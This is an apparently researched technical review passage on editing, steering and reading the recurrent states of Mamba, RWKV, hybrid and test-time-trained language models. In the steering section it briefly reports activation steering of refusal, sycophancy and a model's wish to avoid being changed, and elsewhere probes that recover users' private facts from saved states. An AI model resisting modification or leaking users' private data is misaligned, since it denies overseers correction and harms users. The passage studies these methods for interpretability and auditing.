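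Endy and colleagues traced how facts flow through Mamba-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Falcon Mamba without changing any weights. There appears to be no published study of rank-one editing in Mamba-2 or in a hybrid model. Mamba-2 also lacks feed-forward layers (*StateX*, 2025), so its projection matrices would be the obvious place to try. Editing a hybrid would require choosing between those matrices, the attention layers and any feed-forward layers, and a fact overwritten in one could still reach the answer through another.

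## Can the recurrent state itself be edited or steered?

A rank-one edit to a slow weight matrix changes a fact for every user of the model, so correcting something stored in a single session means editing the recurrent state instead. Researchers have edited states in several ways. Many of these edits change what the model says, but fewer make it reason from the new content.

### How an edit persists

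Suppose a researcher adds a vector $\delta$ to the state of one Mamba layer after token $s$. Unrolling the recurrence shows how much this changes the layer's output at a later token $i$:

$$C_i \Big(\prod_{k=s+1}^{i} A_k\Big)\,\delta$$

The layer computes $A_k$ and $C_i$ from the output of the layers below, which the edit doesn't affect, so the formula is exact for that layer as long as the text stays the same. The layers above receive a different input and may set their gates differently. Once the model generates a different word, the input to every layer changes.

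The strength of a state edit depends on how often the researcher applies it and how slowly the edited channels forget. For example, if a state of one number has a read gate of 1 and decay factors of 0.5 at token 2 and 0.9 at token 3, adding 1 to the state after token 1 raises the output at token 3 by 0.45. Adding 1 after each of the three tokens raises that output by $0.45 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.35$. At a constant decay factor of 0.99, the total effect of adding 1 after every token approaches 100.

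In a Gated DeltaNet layer, an edit $E$ to the memory matrix changes with every write:

$$E_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,E_{t-1}$$

The layer stores an edit like any other pair, so later writes can overwrite it. Suppose an edit is stored under the key $(1, 0)$ and the model then writes at full strength, without decay, under $(0.6, 0.8)$. A query with $(1, 0)$ now returns only 64% of the edit. A full-strength write under $(1, 0)$ would erase the edit, so a model could undo a correction by processing more text on the same subject.

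An edit to the residual stream lasts only if the layers above write part of it into their own states, and their gates limit how strongly it lasts.

### When an edit changes the state and when it only changes the answer

An edited model may give the desired answer because it used the edited value, or because the edit made that answer more likely regardless of the question. To distinguish these cases, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) propose in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* that an edit changes the computational state only if a later computation uses the edited value according to its meaning.

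If a researcher changes a model's running total from 3 to 5, the model should then answer 7 when told to add 2, and 10 when told to double the total. An edit that only pushes the model towards answering "7" would give 7 both times.

Shih and colleagues fine-tuned transformers with 7 billion parameters on a task of this kind. The model read a series of moves and wrote down its position after each one, including a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They changed the internal vector at the token where the model had written this bit, but left the written token alone. The model computed its next position from the edited bit in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for edits of the same rank in other directions.

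They used two controls to rule out the possibility that the edit simply pushed the model towards an answer. In the first, they kept the edit but changed the next move, and the model's next position changed to match. In the second, they inserted a vector from another run in which the next bit had come out differently. The model followed the current move in 80% of these cases and the other run's outcome in 20%.

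An ordinary steering vector, built by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads, did nearly as well at changing the answer, producing the target position in 64.3% of new cases. But at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the directions that the successful edits had used. In two language tasks, translation and putting verbs into the past tense, effective steering vectors were 26 and 77 times as long as the typical change between the model's own activations for the two kinds of prompt. When scaled down to that typical length, they had little effect.

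These experiments used transformers, so their numerical results don't carry over to recurrent states. The criterion still applies because it depends only on the model's behavior after the edit.

### The first attempts

The first steering experiments on Mamba and RWKV adapted a method called contrastive activation addition. Paulo and colleagues ran a model on pairs of prompts, one showing a behaviour and the other its opposite, and averaged the internal vectors for each kind. The difference between the averages is a steering vector. For the recurrent state $s_\ell$ of layer $\ell$ and a behaviour $z$, it is

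$$v_\ell = \mathbb{E}[s_\ell \mid z] - \mathbb{E}[s_\ell \mid \neg z]$$

They multiplied this vector by a number, usually between −3 and 3, and added the result while the model ran. The test questions offered two answers and covered seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and a wish to avoid being changed. One question asked whether the model consented to a change that would make it use more slang.

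Steering through the residual stream changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model and 0.2 in a transformer of similar size. It had little effect on sycophancy or refusal in either model. These are the largest effects at any layer, so steering at a layer chosen in advance would probably have had less effect.

Steering through the state also worked in Mamba and in a 7-billion-parameter RWKV model. Steering through both the state and the residual stream usually had a slightly larger effect than steering through the residual stream alone, but a smaller effect than the two separate effects combined. Paulo and colleagues suggest that editing the residual stream already changes the state, so editing the state directly adds less.

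Adding a state vector also steered the content of RWKV's writing. The prompt asked for a story about dogs, and the vector was added once, at the last token before the response. A vector made by subtracting the state for an instruction to write in English from the state for an instruction to use French produced a story in French about a dog named Harry. A vector made the same way from instructions to write about hate and love, with love subtracted, produced a story about sullen dogs with scorched fur. With a vector for the style of a text message, added at double strength, the whole story was "U ok?"

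A single addition was therefore enough to affect a whole response. The edit itself may not have lasted that long, because the model's output is fed back as input, and a few French words make more French likely. The stories also can't meet Shih and colleagues' criterion, since a change of language or tone doesn't produce a particular value for a later step to use.

### Replacing one concept with another

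Lenses allow more specific edits. The Jacobian lens, used earlier to read words from a state, also gives each word a direction in the state. Moving the state along that direction tends to make the model output the word. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* tests two ways of using these directions to replace a source concept with a target concept. Let $x$ be the state written as one vector, and let $a$ and $b$ be the directions for the source and the target, each scaled to length one.

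Coordinate exchange measures how much of each direction the state contains and swaps the two amounts:

$$x' = x + V(P - I)V^{+}x$$

The columns of $V$ are $a$ and $b$, its pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ gives the amount of each in the state, and $P$ swaps the two amounts. When $a$ and $b$ have length one, this reflects the state across the hyperplane midway between them. If the state already contains more of the target than of the source, the swap moves it toward the source instead.

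Sign-guarded steering removes that risk by always pushing towards the target:

$$x' = x + |x^\top a|\,(b - a)$$

An older rule, signed transfer, uses the same formula without the absolute value. The table applies all three rules to a state of two numbers. The first number measures the source concept and the second measures the target concept.

| Rule | Starting from (2, 0.5) | Starting from (−2, 0.5) |
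|---|---|---|
| Coordinate exchange | (0.5, 2) | (0.5, −2) |
| Signed transfer | (0, 2.5) | (0, −1.5) |
| Sign-guarded steering | (0, 2.5) | (−4, 2.5) |

From the second starting point, only sign-guarded steering increases the target, while the other two rules reduce it. Sign-guarded steering also makes the source number more negative, so it doesn't simply replace one value with another.

### Making a model name a concept

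To test the edits, the researchers gave each model a few example questions and answers, such as naming a fruit or an instrument, and then asked it to name something from a new category. Before editing, a Mamba-1 model asked for a country answered "Canada" and ranked "Brazil" twentieth. The researchers then edited the state and the residual stream at every position of the prompt, across roughly the middle half of the layers. They used only target words that had ranked below the top ten, and counted an edit as successful if the target entered the model's top five predictions.

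| Model | Exchange, both places | Sign-guarded, both places | Exchange, state only | Sign-guarded, state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 85 of 446 | 426 of 446 | 31 of 446 | 290 of 446 |
| Mamba-2 | 114 of 335 | 333 of 335 | 1 of 335 | 258 of 335 |
| Mamba-3 | 207 of 728 | 677 of 728 | 7 of 728 | 662 of 728 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 130 of 621 | 621 of 621 | 0 of 621 | 489 of 621 |

Editing the residual stream and the state together produced the increases from 114 to 333 and from 130 to 621. Sign-guarded edits to the residual stream alone already reached 291 in Mamba-2 and 605 in Nemotron. Editing the state alone also worked in every model, and in Mamba-2 it put the target first in 203 of the 335 trials.

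The direction of the edit mattered. When the researchers reversed it in Mamba-2's state, no trial succeeded and the target's rank fell every time. Random state edits of the same size failed in every trial on Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, and succeeded in at most 17 trials on the other two models. The two rules are harder to compare, because sign-guarded edits can add up to larger changes in the state and the researchers didn't match the sizes.

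Editing both the state and the residual stream can also work worse than editing the state alone. In the Mamba-1 example, a sign-guarded edit to the state raised "Brazil" from twentieth to second place. Adding the same kind of edit to the residual stream dropped it to 11,560th, and the model's top prediction became a fragment of a word.

A model naming the target concept after an edit is weak evidence that its memory changed. The lens finds directions that make a model say a word, so a successful edit along one of them mainly shows that the lens has found a way to influence the output. To meet the criterion, the model has to use the new concept beyond naming it.

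### Making a model use the concept

The researchers tested this with 90 questions in which the model must work out an unnamed concept before answering. If a question asks for a first name, an edit that replaces Einstein with Newton should make the model answer "Isaac". Edits applied to both places often made it say "Newton" instead.

The table shows results for sign-guarded steering as counts out of 90 questions. The first column shows how many of the original questions each model could answer before any edit.

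| Model | Original question correct, no edit | Requested answer, state edited | Requested answer, both edited | Named the new concept instead, both edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 20 | 1 | 4 | 55 |
| Mamba-2 | 25 | 2 | 6 | 37 |
| Mamba-3 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 74 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 49 | 5 | 1 | 73 |

The unedited Mamba models each gave the requested answer once by chance, so Mamba-1's single success in the state column isn't evidence that the edit worked. Mamba-3 is the exception. In one question, the researchers replaced "elephant" with "snake", which should change the answer to "tongue". The state edit produced "tongue", while editing both places produced "snake". The same happened to 11 of the 16 successes. The push on the output seems to have overridden a computation that would otherwise have used the new concept, although the researchers don't claim to have shown the mechanism.

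Sixteen out of 90 is low, but Mamba-3 answered only 27 of the original questions correctly. Signed transfer did a little better with a lens that counts only the state's effect on its layer's immediate output, succeeding on 19 of 90 questions, compared with 1 for random directions. In a separate run with 84 questions, it succeeded on 22, including 14 of the 29 that the unedited model had answered correctly.

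These are the strongest signs that an edit to a recurrent state can satisfy the criterion, because the model applied a relation to the edited concept. They still lack the control that Shih and colleagues used, in which the edit stays the same while the operation changes. A second test came closer by asking for facts about a named item, such as a country's capital, so an edit from France to Canada should produce "Ottawa". Sign-guarded edits to the state alone raised the number of requested answers in 192 trials from 2 to 10 for Mamba-3 and from 0 to 12 for Nemotron, but brought no improvement for Mamba-1 or Mamba-2.

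A concept can be easy to read from a state but hard to change there. The state lens read Mamba-2 well, but signed transfer in that model's state produced the requested answer in only 1 of 90 trials, the same number as with no edit.

### Naming a concept placed in the state

In a third experiment, the researchers inserted a concept instead of replacing one. They told the model that someone might inject a thought into its activations and asked whether it detected one. While the model processed the question, they added a word's direction to its state, at eight times the average size of the activations there. They then supplied the start of the model's reply, in which it reported detecting a thought, and checked whether the next word it predicted was the injected one.

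Nemotron named the word in 93 of 99 trials, Mamba-3 in 49 of 101, Mamba-2 in 4 of 99, and Mamba-1 in none. When the researchers injected the word into the residual stream instead, Mamba-3 named it in 6 trials and the other three models in none.

In one trial the word was "lightning", which ranked 25,338th among Nemotron's predictions without the injection and first with it. The supplied reply already included a yes, so the test can't show that a model notices an injection. It also can't distinguish a model reporting what its state contains from one that the injection has made more likely to say "lightning". Still, injection worked in 93 trials on Nemotron's state and in none on its residual stream, so editing the state can affect the output in a way that a strong edit to the residual stream did not.

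### Amplifying a bottleneck

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, used steering to try to improve a model's performance rather than change what it says. They identified layer 20 of a 130-million-parameter Mamba model as a place where they believed too much information passed through too few parameters. In that layer they selected the 668 of 768 units whose values varied most across texts. They multiplied 435 of these by 5, because removing any one of them lowered accuracy by more than 2%. They multiplied another 155, whose removal made little difference, by 2.

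The recorded values are called hidden states, but they form a single vector of 768 numbers per token, the same width as the model's embeddings, whereas Mamba's recurrent state keeps 16 numbers for each channel. The intervention therefore seems to scale a layer's activations for the current token, and it affects the memory only through what later layers write.

The paper's main result is an average improvement of 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks. It plots the underlying scores but doesn't tabulate them, so readers can't recompute the average. The seven models appear to include two modified versions of the first Mamba model, one of which is the steered model. For Mamba alone, the paper reports an average gain of 23.32% and a largest gain of 17.5%, on IFEval, a test of following instructions. An average can't exceed the largest value unless one figure is a relative change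 and the other is in percentage points, which the paper doesn't specify.

The paper's own tables don't support the IFEval gain either. They give an accuracy of 72.5% before steering and 72.5% after it. A separate table of long-context tests does show improvements, and they are smaller in the largest model:

| Mamba model | RULER | Long Range Arena | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million parameters | 72.6 → 78.3 | 52.0 → 60.9 | 83.8 → 87.3 |
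| 1.4 billion | 84.2 → 86.2 | 56.1 → 63.6 | 82.6 → 85.9 |
| 2.8 billion | 85.1 → 86.8 | 65.6 → 67.5 | 84.4 → 87.1 |

The texts in the LongBench column were all cut to 256 tokens, and all three models already had 100% accuracy on them. The smallest model's gain there came from its confidence and calibration scores.

Other measurements raise doubts about the explanation. Removing all the selected units together raised accuracy on ordinary text from 63.5% to 78.0%, although the researchers had chosen most of them because removing each one alone did harm. In the search for the best multiplier, factors of 1.5, 2 and 5 gave 43.0%, 47.4% and 48.5%, against a baseline of 47.0%. The 1.5-point gain from a factor of 5 is smaller than the 4.4-point difference between factors of 1.5 and 2. Steering may help some of these models, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The experiment also doesn't test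 the criterion, because multiplying activations doesn't replace one value with another that a later step could use.

### Correcting a stored fact

Suppose an assistant's state records that a user is moving to Lisbon, but the user is moving to Madrid. An operator who edits the state would want the assistant to say "Madrid" when asked about the city, recommend Spanish lessons instead of Portuguese ones, and keep the user's other details unchanged. The lens experiments mostly measured whether the model gives the new answer when asked directly. Their results on inferences from the edited fact suggest that a strong edit could make the assistant answer "Madrid" when the user asks which language to learn.

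Lens edits also can't insert an address or a phone number, because the lens covers only single tokens. Sign-guarded steering adds the target without ensuring that the old value is gone. In the earlier test, removing lens directions from Mamba-2's state did not stop it from answering correctly.

A simpler correction is to state in the text that the city is Madrid and let each layer write the change under its own keys. The update rules suggest that a delta-rule layer would then replace the old value to the extent that the new sentence produces a matching key, while a Mamba-2 layer would hold both values until the old one faded.

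If the operator still has the text, correcting the error and replaying the text avoids the problem and also gives a standard for judging a direct edit. The operator could run the model from the edited state and from the replayed state on the same questions, including some that depend on the city without naming it and some about unrelated details, and compare the answers. None of these steering experiments makes that comparison. Transplanting a whole state, as Fu and colleagues did, at least inserts values the model computed itself, but it also replaces everything else in the state.

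## In hybrid models, what does the recurrent state hold that the attention cache does not?

A hybrid model builds its recurrent state and its attention cache from the same text, so replacing "Lisbon" with "Madrid" in the recurrent state would leave "Lisbon" in the cache. Nearly all large models with recurrent layers are hybrids, so an auditor has to know which store holds which kind of information. The stores also differ greatly in size. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (Kvedaras and Rasymas, 2026) reports that, for a prompt of about 64,000 tokens, Qwen3.8-27B keeps 4.2 gigabytes of attention cache and about 0.15 gigabytes of recurrent state.

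### Keeping one store and discarding the other

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, separated the recurrent state from the attention cache in nine hybrid models. Their method, split-prefill, divides each prompt into a context and a question. The model read the context and built both stores as usual. Before it read the question, the researchers either kept both stores, set only the recurrent state to zero, or emptied only the attention cache. The model then read the question with all its layers working.

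Two of the four tasks required the model to recall an exact item, either the value under one key in a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries or the element at a given position in a short list. The other two tested how the model answered. In one, the context told the model to answer only in a certain language, and the question followed in English. In the other, the context described a persona, such as a pirate, and a separate language model judged whether the answer to a neutral question matched the persona.

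The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models, according to which store the researchers kept.

| Model | Dictionary, cache | Dictionary, state | Language, cache | Language, state | Persona, cache | Persona, state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89 | 0 | 1 | 70 | 14 | 49 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99 | 0 | 8 | 83 | 31 | 66 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 64 | 0 | 1 | 79 | 6 | 28 |
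| Falcon-H1-34B | 85 | 0 | 25 | 41 | 33 | 18 |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 94 | 0 | 0 | 77 | 14 | 80 |

With both the recurrent state and the attention cache, these models answered at least 99% of the dictionary questions correctly and used the right language at least 94% of the time. With only the attention cache, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, the main subjects of the study, kept between 64% and 98% of their full accuracy on the two exact tasks. With only the recurrent state, they scored zero on both, even when the dictionaries and lists were very short, so limited capacity is probably not the cause.

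The pattern for manner is weaker in the larger Falcon-H1 models. The 34-billion-parameter version kept a persona better from the cache than from the state, and so did the 7-billion-parameter version by a small margin. Falcon-H1 runs attention and recurrence side by side in every layer, whereas the other models alternate them. This design can't fully explain the difference, since the smallest Falcon-H1 shares it and follows the general pattern.

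A software fault can produce the same zeros. Most public code for hybrid models ignores a restored recurrent state, without raising an error, if the next input contains more than one token. The model then runs as if it had read no context. To detect this, Afendulev and colleagues compared the model's output scores after a restored state with its scores after a zero state. In one model the difference was exactly zero until they fed in the question one token at a time. An auditor who reloads a snapshot needs to make the same comparison.

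### Combining stores from two contexts

Models also never encounter an empty store in training, so part of the collapse could be due to disruption. The same researchers addressed this with a second method, state-swap, which combines two complete stores from different contexts. Each context had its own language instruction and its own dictionary, with the same key mapped to a different value in each. The researchers gave the model the attention cache from context A and the recurrent state from context B, then asked it about the key.

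In Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Falcon-H1-3B, at least 99% of answers gave the value from A in the language of B. The rate was 87% to 89% in Falcon-H1-7B and about 72% in Falcon-H1-34B, which sometimes gave the value from A in the wrong language.

This shows which store controls each part of the answer, but not whether B's state also contained B's dictionary, because a strong signal from the attention layers could outweigh a weak one from the state.

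The cache also contains the language instruction. Afendulev and colleagues asked the models to name the language specified in the context. With only the cache, Qwen3.5-9B gave the language's English name 90% of the time and its native name 5% of the time. With only the state, it gave the English name 10% of the time and the native name 95% of the time. An auditor who searched the cache would find the instruction to answer in French, but the cache alone would not make the model follow it. The test covered only 20 languages, and the smallest and largest Falcon-H1 models didn't show this pattern.

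### Recognising a topic without recalling the words

The researchers then asked each model whether a word had appeared in a list. Some lists contained the word, some contained only its close associates (such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream" for "sleep"), and some contained unrelated words. The table shows how often each model answered yes when it had only the recurrent state.

| Model | Word present | Absent, associates present | Absent, list unrelated |
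|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 98% | 87% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93% | 89% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48% | 29% | 1% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 72% | 45% | 0% |

With only the attention cache, Qwen3.5-4B never accepted a word that wasn't on the list, but it missed 29% of the words that were. With only the recurrent state, it could tell that a list was about sleep but could hardly tell whether "sleep" was on it. So the model does get some information about content from its recurrent state, despite the zero on the dictionary task.

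A related test used compound words, such as asking whether a list containing "sunflower" and "moonlight" also contained "sunlight". With only the state, Qwen3.5-4B answered yes 32% of the time when both parts had appeared in the list, 18% when only the first had, and 5% when only the second had. Afendulev and colleagues infer that the state preserves the parts of words but loses the link between them. Qwen3.5-27B doesn't fit that account, since it answered yes about half the time whether one part or both had appeared.

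### Recurrent layers prepare the lookup

Zeng and colleagues, who had traced the start of retrieval in Qwen3.5-9B to attention layer 19, found that the recurrent layers help retrieve exact items, even if the items themselves come only from the attention cache. Their prompts listed eight pairs, such as mango=wood, and asked for the value of one key. They set the output of one block of consecutive recurrent layers to zero at a time.

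Removing the recurrent block just before layer 19 of Qwen3.5-9B reduced that layer's attention to the correct entry from 0.83 to 0.06, but the model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers found the value. In two smaller hybrids, removing the block before the lookup lowered accuracy to 13% (Qwen3.5-0.8B) and 0% (a 1-billion-parameter Granite 4.0). Removing the first recurrent block also destroyed retrieval in Qwen3.5-9B. But that block wasn't serving as a memory in this task, since replacing it with a fixed linear map applied to each token separately caused no loss of accuracy.

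To find out what the block before layer 19 contributes, the researchers ran two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions. They stopped both runs just before the last token and copied the recurrent states of the block's three layers from one run to the other. In 99% of pairs, the model then answered the other prompt's question. Copying the states of two earlier blocks had no effect, and neither did copying the block's input at the last token. The recurrent states of these three layers therefore held the identity of the key the question asked about.

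The block could influence either layer 19's query or the stored keys. To find out which, Zeng and colleagues recomputed the attention with one of the two taken from a run without the block. Attention favoured the correct entry in all of the prompts when the keys came from that run, but in only about half when the query did. The recurrent layers thus build the query, and softmax attention uses it to look up the value.

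Blocks in separately trained models seem to do the same job, even though Granite 4.0 uses Mamba-2 layers and Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet. The researchers replaced two blocks of a 7-billion-parameter Granite model with the Qwen3.5-9B block, using fitted linear maps to convert between the models' internal vectors. Accuracy was 94%, compared with 0% when the two blocks were removed without a replacement and 18% when the Qwen block's recurrent part was switched off. The reverse exchange worked much less well. In Qwen3.5-27B, several blocks share the task, and removing them all left accuracy at 100%, so a larger model can have other ways to reach the same answer.

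These results are compatible with those from split-prefill, where the model read the question after the researchers had emptied the recurrent state. Its recurrent layers could therefore build the query from the question itself.

### A lookup after the last attention layer

Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, found a similar division of work on questions that need two steps. A story says the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, and the model must say where the ball is. The question doesn't mention Alice, so the model must first work out her name and then use it as a key to look up her location. In four hybrids, recurrent layers carried the name to an attention layer, where a few heads retrieved her location.

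They also found that recurrent layers do a lookup of their own. The hybrids they tested have between two and eight recurrent layers after the last attention layer. The researchers replaced the memory in those layers, at the final token, with memory from a second story that either matched the original's facts or swapped Alice's and Bob's places. In Nemotron-H 8B, the swap multiplied the odds of Bob's original place against Alice's by 2.7. Swapping two places that the question didn't concern multiplied the odds by only 1.06.

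Three other hybrids showed smaller effects, down to a factor of about 1.3, and three showed none. Nvidia had made one of the models that showed an effect from one that showed none. In Nemotron-H, the effect disappeared when the stories used numbers instead of locations. The model's first choice also usually stayed the same, because the last attention layer already favored the original place by a wide margin.

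Kale and colleagues' result therefore contradicts the strong interpretation of split-prefill, that the model cannot search the recurrent state by key. Afendulev and colleagues counted an answer only if its first word matched exactly, and that score can stay at zero even when the odds change 2.7-fold. The two experiments also used different models, which could explain the difference in results.

### Moving a state into another model

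Kvedaras and Rasymas wanted one model to take over another's conversation without rereading it. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.8-27B both have 48 recurrent layers whose states have the same shape, so the researchers could copy each state $S_h$ directly and then correct it with two fitted matrices:

$$\hat{S}_h = A_h S_h B_h$$

Fitted linear maps, one set per layer, converted the attention keys and values. The whole translator was then trained so that the receiving model's predictions matched its predictions after reading the text itself.

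Qwen3.8-27B continued from the translated stores about as well as from its own. It found a hidden access code in all 12 test prompts of 128,000 tokens, and its question answering and chat scores matched its normal ones. The uncorrected copy did almost as well on these tests, so the two generations of this model family evidently write nearly interchangeable states. Similar shape isn't enough, since copying the same model's states into the differently built Qwen3.8-Flash-Next hurt performance, and that pair needed the fitted correction.

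Qwen3.8-27B found none of 40 access codes when it had only the attention cache or only the recurrent states. In split-prefill, by contrast, Qwen3.5-27B answered 99% of dictionary questions from the cache alone. The position of the question probably explains the difference. In the translation experiments, the receiving model processes only the marker that opens its reply, and the other model reads the question. Emptying the states therefore removes the question from the recurrent layers, which build the query according to Zeng and colleagues. Kvedaras and Rasymas didn't test this explanation.

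Another pair of models separates the contributions of the attention cache and the recurrent states more clearly. With an early translator from a Kimi model with no recurrent layers into Kimi Linear, the receiver recalled 13% of the codes. Giving the receiver its own cache in a single attention layer raised recall to 100%, while giving it its own states in all 20 recurrent layers resulted in only 3%.

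Copying states also transferred habits between models. On one reading test, Qwen3.5-27B begins 32% of its answers with a space, and Qwen3.8-27B never does. With states copied from Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 did so 28% of the time, and the fitted correction removed the habit. Qwen3.8 refused to reveal 2 of 100 access codes and Qwen3.5 refused none, but Qwen3.5 refused 6 after receiving corrected states from Qwen3.8. The researchers attribute these refusals to the state, but uncorrected copies of the same states produced none, so the correction or the attention maps may be responsible.

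### Why a probe can succeed where exact recall fails

Afendulev and colleagues got no exact recall from the states of three Qwen3.5 models. But Fu and colleagues trained a probe that usually identified a person's private condition from part of Qwen3.5-2B's state. The results are compatible, partly because the tasks require different amounts of information.

If the four possible conditions are equally common and the errors fall evenly on the wrong ones, the probe's 83.6% accuracy amounts to about 1.1 bits of information per person. Its 43.0% on the arbitrary "vault word" amounts to about 0.1 bits. Picking one of 15 to 30 different values in a dictionary takes 3.9 to 4.9 bits, and the model must also rank that value above every other word in its vocabulary. A probe could identify a condition from a general trace of its meaning, like the one that led Qwen3.5-4B to accept "sleep", but such a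 trace would help much less with an arbitrary word.

The probe also has freer access to the state than the model does. During training, it can give any weight to any number it receives, whatever its layer. A recurrent layer can read its own matrix only with the queries it computes, and later layers must then turn the result into the right word. With an empty cache, the attention layers that normally finish the lookup have nothing from the context to read. Afendulev and colleagues therefore limit their claim to what each store causes the model to do and leave probing to future work.

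Testing these explanations requires reading the same saved states from one model in several ways. Researchers could give Qwen3.5-4B conversations that contain private facts, each drawn from a list of 4, 16 or 64 possible values. They would record the model's free answer and the listed value it scores highest when it has only the recurrent state. They would then train a probe on states from other people's conversations to choose from the same list. If the model chose from the list as accurately as the probe but failed at free answers, the ease of choosing would explain the gap. If the probe did clearly better than the model's own choice, the state would contain information that the model doesn't use when it chooses. Lists of values with similar meanings would show whether either method recovers the fact or only its topic.

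Researchers could avoid using an empty cache by pairing each state with the cache of a matched conversation that never mentions the fact. They could adapt most of the procedure from Fu and colleagues' transplants, which exchanged response rules. If the transplanted state moved the model towards the right value, deleting the fact from the attention cache would leave a usable copy in the state. If it didn't, and the probe still succeeded, the remaining risk would come from people who can obtain the state and probe it.

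## What does a memory trained while the model runs store, and does comparing its weights before and after show it?

A test-time-trained memory consists of network weights that the model changes by gradient descent as it reads. An inspector can try comparing these weights before and after reading, as researchers often do when they study fine-tuning. In the simplest designs, the difference is one of the matrices already described and is subject to the same limits on interpretation. In deeper designs, the difference is harder to interpret.

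### What the model updates

A TTT layer (TTT is short for test-time training) takes the place of attention and contains a small network of its own. For each token it computes a key, a value and a query. It takes a gradient step that moves the network's output for the key towards the value, then passes the query through the updated network to get the layer's output. TTT-MLP, a common version, uses a network with two layers. Titans adds momentum and forgetting. Chen (2026), in *Mela*, writes this kind of update as

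$$W_t = \alpha_t W_{t-1} + m_t, \qquad m_t = \mu_t\, m_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

where $\eta_t$ is the step size, $\mu_t$ sets how much of the earlier steps carries over, and $\alpha_t$ fades old content. Chen treats the gradient as a measure of surprise, so unexpected text changes the weights more.

LaCT, another TTT layer, updates a gated network on chunks of thousands of tokens, which makes better use of the hardware. *MoNe* (Cho, Chae and colleagues, 2026) attaches a similar network to every layer of an existing transformer and keeps the transformer's own weights frozen.

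In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) use part of the language model as the memory. Their method, TTT-E2E, updates feed-forward layers in place in the last quarter of the model's blocks. Each of those blocks also has a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed to protect what the model learned in training. The attention layers cover only about the latest 8,000 tokens, so older material can affect the output only through the updated weights.

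The memory can also be a set of inputs, as in *GradMem* (Kuratov, Kairov and colleagues, 2026), which places a few vectors in front of the text like extra tokens. A few gradient steps adjust these vectors until the model can reproduce a document from them, and the model then answers questions without the document.

| System | What the loss measures | How often the model updates |
|---|---|---|
| TTT-MLP | Squared error between the output for a key and its value | Every 16 tokens by default |
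| Titans | The same | Typically every 16 to 64 tokens |
| LaCT | Dot product of the output and the value | Every 2,000 tokens or more |
| MoNe | The same as LaCT | Every 512 tokens |
| TTT-E2E | Error in predicting the next token | About every 1,000 tokens |
| GradMem | Error in reproducing the document | Up to five steps per document |

### What the difference between the weights contains

Suppose the memory is a single matrix $S$ that starts at $S_0$ and returns $S^\top k$ for a key $k$. The dot-product loss is $-v^\top S^\top k$, and its gradient is $-k v^\top$ whatever $S$ contains. With a constant step size $\eta$, the change after $T$ tokens is

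$$S_T - S_0 = \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} k_t v_t^\top$$

This difference is exactly the state of additive linear attention, so many different sets of pairs would produce it. With the squared error as the loss, each gradient step is a delta-rule write, so the difference is the sum of the corrections that the layer stored. Here the starting weights affect the difference, because the memory stores only the part of each value that it doesn't already return. If $S_0$ already returned $v_t$ for $k_t$, the first write under that key would be zero. A small difference is therefore weak evidence that the text was absent.

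Most systems compute all the gradients in a chunk at the weights the chunk started with, so that the hardware can process its tokens in parallel. In the earlier example, the model wrote 3 and then 5 under the same key. With $S_0 = 0$ and a step size of 1, a squared-error memory that updates after every token ends at 5. If both tokens fall in the same chunk and the model adds their corrections, the memory ends at 8, as it would with additive attention, because the model computes both corrections from $S_0$.

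Each token contributes one outer product, so a single step on a chunk of 1,024 tokens changes a linear layer by a matrix of rank at most 1,024. A feed-forward matrix of 2,048 by 8,192 has a maximum rank of 2,048, which the bound reaches after two chunks. An inspector can therefore use the bound to rule some things out only for short texts, as with the span of the stored keys in a recurrent state.

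For a memory with several layers, Loo, Tumma and colleagues (2026), in *ParaTTT*, write the change $\Delta W$ in layer $l$ as

$$\Delta W_t^{(l)} = \alpha_t\, \Delta W_{t-1}^{(l)} - \eta_t^{(l)}\, \delta_t^{(l)}\, \big(h_t^{(l-1)}\big)^\top$$

Here $h_t^{(l-1)}$ is the activation entering the layer from below, and $\delta_t^{(l)}$ is the error signal backpropagated to the layer. The update has the same form as Mamba-2's, with the activation as the key and the scaled error as the value. But the activation depends on the current weights of the layers below, and the error depends on those of the whole network, and earlier tokens have changed all of these weights.

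A memory that multiplies two weights together shows the effect. Both weights start at 1, the key is always 1, the loss is the dot product and the step size is 0.25. A token with value 2 raises each weight by $0.25 \times 2 \times 1 = 0.5$, to 1.5. A token with value −2 then lowers each weight by $0.25 \times 2 \times 1.5 = 0.75$, to 0.75. A single-matrix memory would have returned to its starting point because the two values cancel. Here each weight ends 0.25 below its start because the first token made the second token's write larger. The two tokens' contributions cannot be separated using the final weights alone.

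Anyone with the session's text can replay it and recompute each token's term, but the replay has to use the same approximations as the original run. Loo and colleagues' model processes a prompt by refining an estimate of all the gradients in two rounds, but when it generates text it updates exactly, one token at a time. They found that the results of the two procedures differ more on longer documents, so an exact replay of a prompt can produce a different memory from the one the model used.

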